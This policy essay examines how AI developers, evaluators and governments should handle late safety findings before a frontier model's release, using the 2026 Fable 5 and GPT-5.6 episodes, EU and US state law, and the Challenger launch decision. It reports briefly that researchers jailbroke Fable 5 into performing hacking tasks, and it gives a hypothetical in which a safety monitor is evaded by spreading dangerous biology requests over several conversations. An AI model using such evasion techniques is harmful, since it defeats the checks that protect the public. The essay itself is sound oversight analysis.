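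Reaching the committee could make a difference. Its chair, Zico Kolter, has said that it twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more data caused delays many other times. Not For Private Gain (2026) found this in evidence from a trial involving Altman. Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. Outsiders don't know which models these were or what worried the committee, so the cases don't show how it would respond to an outside evaluator or what would happen if the chief executive objected.

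OpenAI could add a sentence to each of the four agreements giving assessors the right to present an urgent finding to the committee before the go/no-go decision. This would achieve most of the good a veto would. A veto would go too far, because assessors can be wrong, they don't have to answer to the people who would have benefited from the model, and a company that feared a veto would be even choosier about whom it let in.

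### How Anthropic's arrangement compares

Anthropic gave METR more time than OpenAI has given Transluce. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and interviewed employees about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, for a total of roughly 28 person-weeks.

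Even after eleven weeks, METR's main estimate was very uncertain. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some questions stay hard even with that much time, so an evaluator who is still unsure after nine days may not have been slow or careless.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR share its broadest conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also let METR list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions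 made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

McCandlish's argument is stronger here than it would be for most safety findings, because a method for speeding up AI research is itself a risk. The drawback is that readers have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

This work had no formal connection to any release. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, while METR was still on site. McCandlish also said the work was separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. Anthropic has turned to the consulting firm Accenture for those evaluators, and Accenture is setting up an evaluation practice with it. Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing findings already threaten the independence of evaluations under the two companies' September promises.

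### How independent are the evaluators?

An evaluator can be completely honest and still depend on the company it is judging. Four questions help to show how much.

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from the companies it evaluates, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce isn't accepting payment either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it devices and workspace. This support is far less worrying than a fee, since neither group could pay its staff with it. Goodfire, by contrast, sells tools for examining models. Zvi relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may be excellent, but it looks more like consulting than an outside check.

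The developer grants access in all of these cases. OpenAI also approves individual Transluce staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Mother Jones treats this approval as a sign that the assessments aren't independent. Some screening is hard to avoid when visitors will see a company's secrets, but OpenAI could use it to keep out a well-qualified critic. Publishing the number of rejections, with a general reason for each, would make that harder.

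Evaluators write their own conclusions, but developers can remove much of the evidence before publication. Letting evaluators disclose that material was redacted is a valuable protection, because a company that removes too much will look as if it has something to hide. This protection is weakest just before a release, because readers need the evidence quickly and negotiating over redactions takes time.

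Transluce's announcement includes no rule about ending the pilot early, but renewal may matter more. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a larger assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect release decisions, but they haven't settled the details. If Transluce publishes a harsh report in January, it will be negotiating for better access with the company it has just criticised.

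If METR lost a developer's goodwill, donations would still pay its staff, but it would lose the access that makes its work worth reading. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

Laws could change that. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, so they won't be able to end outside review altogether, even if they dislike the results. California's new system for approving independent evaluators doesn't require developers to use one. Even the Illinois rule will do little for an evaluator with nine days left, because a company that releases a new model every two or three months could launch several between audits.

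## When can a government hold up a release at the last moment?

Governments in the United States and Europe have little formal power over a model that isn't out yet, though they can apply more pressure than an external evaluator, who can only try to persuade the developer to wait. In June 2026, OpenAI postponed the public launch of a model at the US government's request. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but its powers are designed for models already on the market. California's law and New York's forthcoming one mostly require developers to publish documents.

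### The 30 days in the June order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency, 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

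The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company gives a model to 20 partners on June 1 and to everyone else on June 15, the government could have had it since May 2 and could keep testing it until the public release.

The US order's 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, close to the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as a minimum for most outside evaluations. The US order also allows a developer to offer the government just one week.

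The order is also narrow. The director of the NSA decides which models it covers, using a classified test of hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens wouldn't be covered.

Under the order's terms, a company can release its model on day 31 whatever the government has found. The order has no procedure for extending the 30 days if testing is unfinished, and agencies need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". This part of the order also can't be used to create a mandatory licence, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

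The legal website Just Security points out that Trump couldn't lawfully have made the review compulsory without a statute to support it, and the order doesn't cite one.

### Fable 5, three days after launch

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power against Anthropic. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, the company received a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

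Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who abroad can get sensitive goods and technology. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a letter from the department required a licence before any foreign person could use the models. The letter, which the government never published, reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules about foreign military intelligence.

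Export controls on AI normally target a particular use, such as developing a weapon. The Atlantic Council calls them a poor fit here because the department instead cut off a whole service for all foreigners.

The letter didn't give Anthropic specific reasons. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. According to reports, the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to perform hacking tasks its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same tasks and that cyber defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

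Anthropic was in effect arguing that the jailbreak was real but failed the materiality test, because it wouldn't have changed the decision to release. That may be right, but outsiders can't check because the government hasn't published its evidence. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Even by that account, the two sides talked for only hours before the government shut down the model worldwide.

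On June 26 a second letter exempted certain trusted partners. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with new safeguards on July 1, after a 19-day shutdown.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations even though the licence requirement had ended. A private agreement had replaced the legal order, and outsiders can't read either document.

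### GPT-5.6, just before launch

On June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

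The request came late. The Information reports that Altman told staff on Wednesday, two days before the launch, that the release would be limited. On launch day, he called the limited release "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning to open the model to everyone. It's unclear exactly when the government first asked.

The White House offices don't seem to have invoked any legal power. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary and said it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand.

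The government cited security concerns but didn't publicly identify a dangerous result. It was still building its framework for testing new models. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes a launch post in which OpenAI said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and fixing them.

As far as outsiders can tell, the government was asking for more time to do the job properly. OpenAI's own safety staff also felt they needed more time with GPT-4o, but the company released the model on schedule. The government got its delay, surely in part because it had shut down Anthropic's best model two weeks earlier.

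Besides more time, the government reportedly gained a say in who got access, which the developer normally decides in a staged release. OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), 13 days after the limited preview began.

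### The framework that followed

The agencies finished their framework in early August, and officials went through it with the leading AI companies at the White House on August 4. The companies agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it, so outsiders know about it only from leaks.

According to those leaks, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either phrase. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it.

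Three of the leaked details matter for late requests.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This avoids testing one version and releasing another, but it also means the government will make almost all its findings late. A developer that also submitted an early snapshot would let the government's testers start sooner.

The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this could help with the risks of companies using unreleased models internally. But if the limit applies to safety staff, the developer's own testers would lose time with the release candidate in the last month before launch and might have to ask for more time.

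Finally, the framework leaves out open-weight models. A developer can't take back an open-weight release, so review before release matters more for these models than for hosted ones. US officials have also worried about open-weight models from Chinese companies. An American framework would struggle to reach those models, but that doesn't justify exempting American ones.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The White House then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

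Outsiders still don't know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner (2026) raises in *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, the UK AI Security Institute could lose access to American models before their release, and with it the chance to make a late request.

### What the companies promised in September

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

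- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes any problems they find.

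The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. For now the Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, a considerable change from June.

None of these commitments depends on a release date or gives the government power to delay a launch. The board committee is the most useful part for someone with a late finding, because it's supposed to make sure the company deals with known problems. But it can do that after a release as well as before.

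CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met government officials on December 3 to agree on dates. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, and aim to have the board committees meet to review compliance by January 31, 2027. A committee that meets every few months won't be much help to a tester who finds a problem between meetings, unless its members agree to take urgent calls.

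### Are informal requests a kind of licensing?

Critics from different political camps say that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case. It argues that the government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and tells companies when they can release. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that gets a polite request knows what might follow if it refuses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", Nolan reports.

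OpenAI has never said it felt threatened, and it may have agreed because the request was reasonable. But the sequence of events makes the critics' interpretation hard to dismiss.

The system gives developers less legal protection than a real licence would. Unlike a drug company that petitions the FDA, OpenAI had no right to a written decision by a fixed date. Because OpenAI agreed to the request, there was also no order for a judge to review. Anthropic did receive an order, but American export control law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency action.

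When officials don't give reasons, even a good decision is also harder to trust. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were in court over it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observes that people couldn't tell whether the shutdown was about safety or about hurting a company the government disliked. If officials had a serious safety case, a written finding would have helped them too.

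The opposing argument is that the government sometimes has to act within hours and can't explain why in public. Suppose an intelligence agency learns on a Thursday that a criminal group has a working jailbreak for a model due out on Friday, and plans to use it against hospitals. A public notice could warn the group and teach others the jailbreak, and a month of hearings would take far too long.

Many of the critics agree with part of this. The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, calls security review before release reasonable in principle. She points out that encryption export rules have long had public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment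 methods secret. Companies could therefore tell whether the rules applied to them.

The need for speed and secrecy justifies much less than what the government did in June. An emergency order can take effect at once and still expire after a fixed time. Officials can also keep the details of a jailbreak from the public while sharing them with the company that has to fix it. Anthropic had an especially strong case for being told, since it could have started work on a better filter that evening.

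The Atlantic Council proposes a version that would still let the government act quickly. Before ordering a company to suspend a model already in use, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. They would send it to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it with new evidence. This is very close to a provisional hold, but 30 days is long for a hold before a release, given that the government needed only 13 days with GPT-5.6.

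The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may share less if they know that whatever they share can lead to a shutdown. It therefore says the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer. Under its proposal, the government's civilian testing centre for AI would carry out the reviews, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only after a written finding from that centre.

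### Can the European Commission stop a release in advance?

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones have to assess and reduce the risks, and they can follow the code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused to.

Under the code, a developer gives a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the developer puts the model on the European market. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the developer hands over an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

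The interim report has to give the reasons for going ahead, including why the developer considers the remaining risks acceptable. This is a sensible rule because it gives staff three weeks to finish the paperwork without letting them put off the argument for releasing the model. If the code had existed and Google had sent in an interim report, its late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have been within this limit two weeks after launch. But a developer doesn't have to publish the full report, so outsiders might still have had nothing to read.

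Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission probably can't use these powers to stop a first release in advance. The Act has no approval step, and it largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Commission often knows that a model is coming, because developers have to notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a certain amount of training computation. It can ask questions then, and a company that expects to face the same officials after launch has a good reason to answer them.

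Timing would be a problem even if the Commission had clearer authority. It normally has to give the company its grounds for acting and allow at least ten working days for a reply, although it can shorten that period in an emergency. If it learned on a Monday of a flaw in a model due out that Friday, it usually couldn't act until after the launch. That may be soon enough for a hosted model, which the company can still withdraw, but not for an open-weight model, because copies that people have already downloaded can't be recalled.

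European companies and regulators have stated grounds, a chance to reply and a court to appeal to, none of which Anthropic had in June. The tradeoff is that the Commission takes much longer to act than a government that sends a letter on a Friday afternoon.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they release it. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

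The law has no minimum testing period, and no state official approves the release. But large developers have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework requires a certain test before release, skipping that test to meet a release date could break the law. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of that size.

Large developers must also let employees who work on these risks report a serious danger anonymously, and must tell the person who reported it every month what the company is doing about it. Monthly updates are fine for a slow investigation, but they can arrive too late to help an employee who is worried about a launch within days.

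Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and after later amendments it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature first passed would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that ban, a developer that released a model despite strong late evidence of such a risk would have broken the law. The amended act drops the ban and closely follows California's approach, which requires a published framework and a report by the time of release.

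### If testing is unfinished when the time runs out

Suppose a developer plans to launch a hosted model on Friday, and on Thursday an important test is only half done.

| Rules | Can the developer release on Friday? |
|---|---|
| US executive order | Yes. The 30 days simply end, though officials may ask for a limited release |
| White House Accord | Yes, unless the company's own board committee objects |
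| EU code of practice | Only if it can already justify accepting the risk. The full report can follow within 15 business days |
| California | Yes, if its own framework doesn't require the test and its report is ready |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California |

The European rules are the strictest because the developer has to defend the decision with the evidence it has on Friday. An honest interim report would be easy to write if three other tests already support the conclusion that the model is safe, but very hard if the unfinished test was the main reason to think so.

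In California, whether a developer must finish testing before a release depends on what it promised in its framework. A company that wrote "we will complete expert red-teaming before every release" risks a fine if it launches without doing so, while one that wrote "we may consider further testing" can launch. The law therefore makes clear promises more useful to testers but riskier for companies, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

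The American order has the biggest gap, because nobody has to make a decision by the end of its 30 days. The government can then drop its concern, ask the company to cooperate voluntarily or use export controls. A single ten-day extension would be better than any of these. To get it, the government would have to tell the developer in writing which test was unfinished and what result would change its advice. Under this rule, OpenAI would have known in June what the government was waiting for and when the wait would end.

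## How should a board decide a late request in the days it has?

If an important test is still unfinished on the launch date, nobody can prove that the model is safe or that it is dangerous. The decision then depends on who has the burden of proof. The model launches on time if the person asking for delay has to prove it is dangerous, but waits if the people who want to launch have to prove it is safe.

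The burden can also shift during a meeting without anyone noticing, as it did on January 27, 1986, the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger.

### The night before Challenger

Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had certified on January 9 that the boosters were ready to fly. NASA held its main readiness review on January 15. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that none of the paperwork mentioned problems with the O-rings, the seals in the boosters' joints, although hot gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights.

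On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Cold stiffens the seals, and the engineers feared the seals would close too slowly. They had worried about the seals for months, but the forecast was new, and they raised it the same day.

NASA and Thiokol held a first call at 5:45 pm. Thiokol thought NASA should wait until noon or the afternoon to launch, according to the commission's timeline. One NASA manager heard a recommendation to delay, while another, Stanley Reinartz, heard only questions to look into.

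On a second call at 8:45 pm, Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

NASA's managers challenged the evidence, and some of their objections were fair. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had seen much more soot behind the seals after the coldest launch than after a warm one, but some soot had got past a seal on a 75°F day too. He couldn't quantify the danger when asked. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule "on the eve of launch", after 24 successful flights. He said NASA might not be able to launch until April under that rule.

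Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Then a senior manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. Lund later testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't prove it.

Thiokol's managers returned to the call and recommended launching. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the managers cited inconclusive temperature data. In a normal readiness review, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait, because Thiokol would have had to show that its boosters were ready. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch the next day, killing all seven people on board.

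Nobody could have proved beforehand that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out at the hearings that five of them held, so any proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

The most senior people responsible for the launch didn't know about the argument. Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, decided not to pass it on. Late that night Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to warn that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas, but he didn't mention the seals. The launch director later testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the argument, though hindsight may have influenced his answer.

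Reinartz asked near the end of the call whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly still disagreed, but he felt he had done all he could. A board shouldn't treat silence as agreement when the people who objected have just lost the argument.

### How NASA handles dissent now

After NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, investigators recommended an engineering authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA now gives this independent role to senior engineers, safety specialists and doctors, and funds them separately from the projects they check.

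An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a *formal dissent*. NASA (2020) describes the steps in its governance handbook:

- The employee asks for the dissent to go on record.
- Both sides write down the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations.
- They present these together to the next level of management.
- An employee who isn't satisfied can appeal upwards, as far as the head of NASA.
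- A manager who rejects the dissent has to explain why to the employee and to the managers above.

The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing of a dissent. The dissent needs a clear rationale, and "vague or unyielding opposition" isn't enough.

The joint statement of facts would be the most useful part for an AI board. Before the Challenger launch, the two sides could have agreed that the forecast was 26°F, that the coldest earlier flight was at 53°F, and that the coldest test of the whole sealing system anyone could cite was at 40°F. Aldrich could have read that in a minute and seen that NASA was about to launch at a temperature outside its experience, whichever side was right about the soot.

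A clear way to object can save time. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA engineers, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) warn about "churn". They say it most often arises when a project has accepted a risk and people keep arguing, but nobody files a dissent to force an answer. Churn also includes cases where the threat of a dissent holds up a decision.

NASA forbids retaliation against people who file, but the rule doesn't guarantee a good discussion. In February 2026 the agency published its investigation of the troubled crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Witnesses described yelling in meetings and a climate in which people ignored dissenting views, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*.

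Forty years after Challenger, NASA had given dissenters a much better procedure, but some managers still started from the conclusion they wanted. NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that some leaders had focused on proving the craft fit to fly, which damaged trust, according to Scientific American. He also said that more than 30 launch attempts had led to "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue" (Michigan Public, 2026).

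The handbook's steps also don't include a fixed deadline or an automatic hold. Those omissions matter more for a model due out on Friday than for a project that lasts years.

### A procedure for the last days before a release

The procedure proposed below combines existing rules from several fields. Its time limits are only a guess at what a busy company could manage.

| Step | What the board does | Time limit | Where the idea comes from |
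|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log | Writes down the finding, the model version and what the person wants | One hour | NASA's formal dissent and the FDA's signed statements |
| 2. Check | Asks whether the evidence is new and would matter if true | Same day | The nuclear rule on reopening |
| 3. Hold | Stops the release if the harm could be grave or irreversible | One day, extendable to five | The FDA's test for delaying a drug |
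| 4. Test | Runs the one test most likely to settle the question | Before the hold ends | Anthropic's handling of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 5. Choose | Releases, stages the release, adds safeguards or delays | Last day of the hold | Existing options in developers' frameworks |
| 6. Record | Names the decider and answers the objection | Before any release | Proposals for decision records |

The board splits the burden of proof. The requester must give a concrete reason to doubt the sign-off, but needn't prove that the model is dangerous. After that, if the possible harm is grave, the people who want to release must show that the sign-off still holds. If the harm would be minor and easy to reverse, the release goes ahead unless the board finds a good reason to stop it.

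Suppose a developer plans to release a hosted model on Friday. On Monday morning, a tester reports that the monitor for dangerous biology requests seems to miss some of them when a user spreads them over several conversations. It missed 9 out of 40 such requests.

**Logging the request** takes a few minutes. The tester writes what happened and asks for something specific, such as "Please hold the release until we have tested 400 of these." Reinartz and his colleague left the same call with different ideas of what Thiokol wanted, and one written sentence would have prevented that. The board should also log requests made by chat or in a meeting.

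The board **checks for new evidence** by applying the materiality test. Here the board approved the model because the monitor caught at least 95% of dangerous requests, and a rate near 78% would have changed that decision. If a late request contains no new evidence, the board should refuse it in a short written reply, under the same rules as any other dilatory request. If the board can't tell by the end of the day whether the evidence matters, it should go on to the next step.

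Whether to impose **a provisional hold** depends at first on how bad the harm would be if the tester is right, and help with a biological weapon is clearly bad enough to justify one. One board member should be able to stop the release for 24 hours, and extending that to five days should require a majority. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar rule for outside supervisors, a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

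OpenAI would have to change its rules to let a single member of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) order a one-day hold, because the SAG can't order holds now. The chief executive could promise in advance to respect one, but a promise is easier to break than a rule. A member could use this power to obstruct every release, but each hold would last only a day, the log would show who ordered it and why, and the same member shouldn't be able to order another on the same evidence.

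The launch team can keep preparing during the hold. If the model passes, the company then loses only the days of the hold.

The board should choose the test whose result would change its decision. For the biology monitor, that means trying 400 dangerous requests spread over several conversations. Rerunning every test the model has already passed would use up the hold without answering the question.

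The board should write down what each result will mean before anyone sees it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this for safety reviews in general, comparing it to medical trials, where researchers state in advance what will count as success. The board might decide on these rules:

- If the monitor catches at least 95%, the model comes out as planned.
- If it catches between 80% and 95%, only vetted customers get the model until engineers fix the monitor.
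- If it catches less than 80%, everyone waits.

Sometimes the test that would settle the question takes longer than the board has. Before Artemis II, NASA's crewed flight around the Moon, people worried about the Orion capsule's heat shield. NASA relied on analysis and expressed full confidence in it. A critic quoted by Scientific American expected the mission to succeed but objected that NASA hadn't tested the shield again on an uncrewed flight. An AI board in that position should admit that its short test can't settle the question and decide whether a narrower release would avoid most of the danger.

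**Choosing what to do** is simple if the result is clear, but harder if the hold ends without an answer. If the possible harm is grave, the model shouldn't go to the general public until the board can again explain why the risk is acceptable. Thiokol and NASA treated "inconclusive" as permission to launch Challenger. Before any request arrives, a board should decide that it won't treat an inconclusive result as permission to release.

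That default doesn't always mean a long delay. A staged release makes sense for a hosted model if the danger comes from a few malicious users whom the developer can keep out. An extra safeguard works if engineers can build and test it in time, since an untested fix adds another unknown. If neither is enough, the developer can postpone the release or drop that version, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

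In the example, the monitor catches 352 of the 400 requests, or 88%. On Thursday the board recommends a release to vetted customers on Friday, with general access once the fixed monitor passes the same test.

### When the developer wants to test later

If the developer asks to postpone an assessment that was meant to inform the release, the board should delay the release by the same amount of time. Otherwise the developer could release any model on time by postponing the assessments it was least likely to pass.

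The developer might argue instead that the test is unnecessary, for example because a newer test covers the same danger. That can be true, but the launch team shouldn't be able to decide it alone. At NASA, anyone who wants to skip a requirement must provide a written reason and an evaluation of the risk, and tell the next level of management. Whoever set the requirement normally makes the decision.

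The Challenger accident shows why the notice to senior managers matters. In July 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of damage to the seals. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before the accident, and neither Aldrich nor the official above him knew about the constraint or the waivers.

### Who signs, and who is protected

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of every important decision before the company acts on it. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. Someone would add later what happened. For the biology monitor, it might read:

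- **Evidence:** The monitor missed 9 of 40 split requests on Monday and 48 of 400 on Wednesday.
- **Objection:** A tester wanted to hold the model back from everyone until the fix was ready.
- **Decision:** The chief executive approved access for 200 vetted companies only, and signed at 4 pm on Thursday.
- **Reasons:** The developer had checked these companies' identities and could cut off any of them within minutes.
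- **Still reversible?** Yes, because the developer hosts the model.

The decider's name matters because a large meeting can leave it unclear who is responsible. But a signed decision is much less informative if it leaves out the objections. Joe Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster programme, signed the company's fax recommending the Challenger launch. The NASA official who later saw the fax told the commission he hadn't known that almost all the engineers were still opposed.

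Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish only a summary, while an outside supervisor would see the full record, including who objected. The summary would leave out the objector's name so that a junior employee could say no safely, but the name of anyone who overrode a warning would be public. This seems right, because people with the power to decide need less protection than those without it.

In a small team, removing an objector's name may not hide who they are, because everyone may know who spent the week testing the monitor. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore compare objectors to Toyota workers, who can pull a cord to stop the production line and must not be punished for it. An AI developer could go further and check a year later whether objectors had received worse reviews or fewer promotions than their colleagues.

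If the tester still disagrees on Thursday, they should be able to take the joint statement of facts to the chief executive and then to the board of directors, with a few hours at each level. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a time limit on each step of escalation.

If something later goes wrong, investigators should judge the decision by what the board knew at the time. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking whether people disclosed the evidence, stated how uncertain it was, answered the warning in writing and refrained from retaliating against the critic. A board that did all this may still have released a flawed model. Punishing that board for bad luck would teach other boards to refuse every release, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

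Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit if more companies keep such records. Their proposal is also untested at AI developers. But filling in a one-page record takes very little time compared with a launch delay, and a board that can't do it probably isn't ready to decide.

### Is a five-day hold worth the money?

A board can also estimate whether a hold is worth its cost. All the numbers in this example are invented.

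Suppose 2% of models that pass safety sign-off have a certain serious flaw. A particular warning sign appears in 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, the board would expect this:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No warning | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 models with a warning, 16 have the flaw, so a warning raises the chance of a flaw from 2% to about 14% (16 ÷ 114). The warning is still probably a false alarm, but that alone doesn't determine whether the board should hold the model.

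The hold is worth it if:

*chance of a flaw × chance that the retest catches it × loss avoided > cost of the delay*

Suppose the retest catches 90% of flaws and takes five days, and each day of delay costs $10 million. Given the warning, the chance that a flaw exists and the retest catches it is 0.14 × 0.9. Dividing the $50 million cost of delay by that chance gives a break-even loss of about $396 million (using the unrounded 14%). The board should hold the release if catching the flaw would avoid a larger loss than that. Without the warning, the chance of a flaw would be only 2%, and the break-even loss would be about $2.8 billion.

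If the retest finds nothing, the board can be confident again. If the retest never flags a sound model by mistake, 98 sound models and an average of 1.6 flawed ones would pass, so the chance that a passing model is flawed is about 1.6%, slightly lower than before the warning.

A warning helps only if it is more common in flawed models than in sound ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are flawed, and warnings appear for 10% of both flawed and sound models. The board would then expect warnings for 2 flawed models and 98 sound ones, so the chance of a flaw after a warning is still 2%. Likewise, if a tester asks for another week before every release, the board learns nothing about this model from the request alone, although it might still learn something from the tester's results.

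A second warning raises the chance from 14% to about 57% if it comes from another tester who finds a different sign that is just as reliable and independent of the first. If the second tester only repeats what the first one said, the chance stays at 14%.

A faster, weaker test may be the better choice. Suppose a one-day test catches 60% of flaws and costs $10 million in delay. It is worth running if it could avoid a loss of more than about $119 million. The five-day test is better only if the loss avoided is above $950 million.

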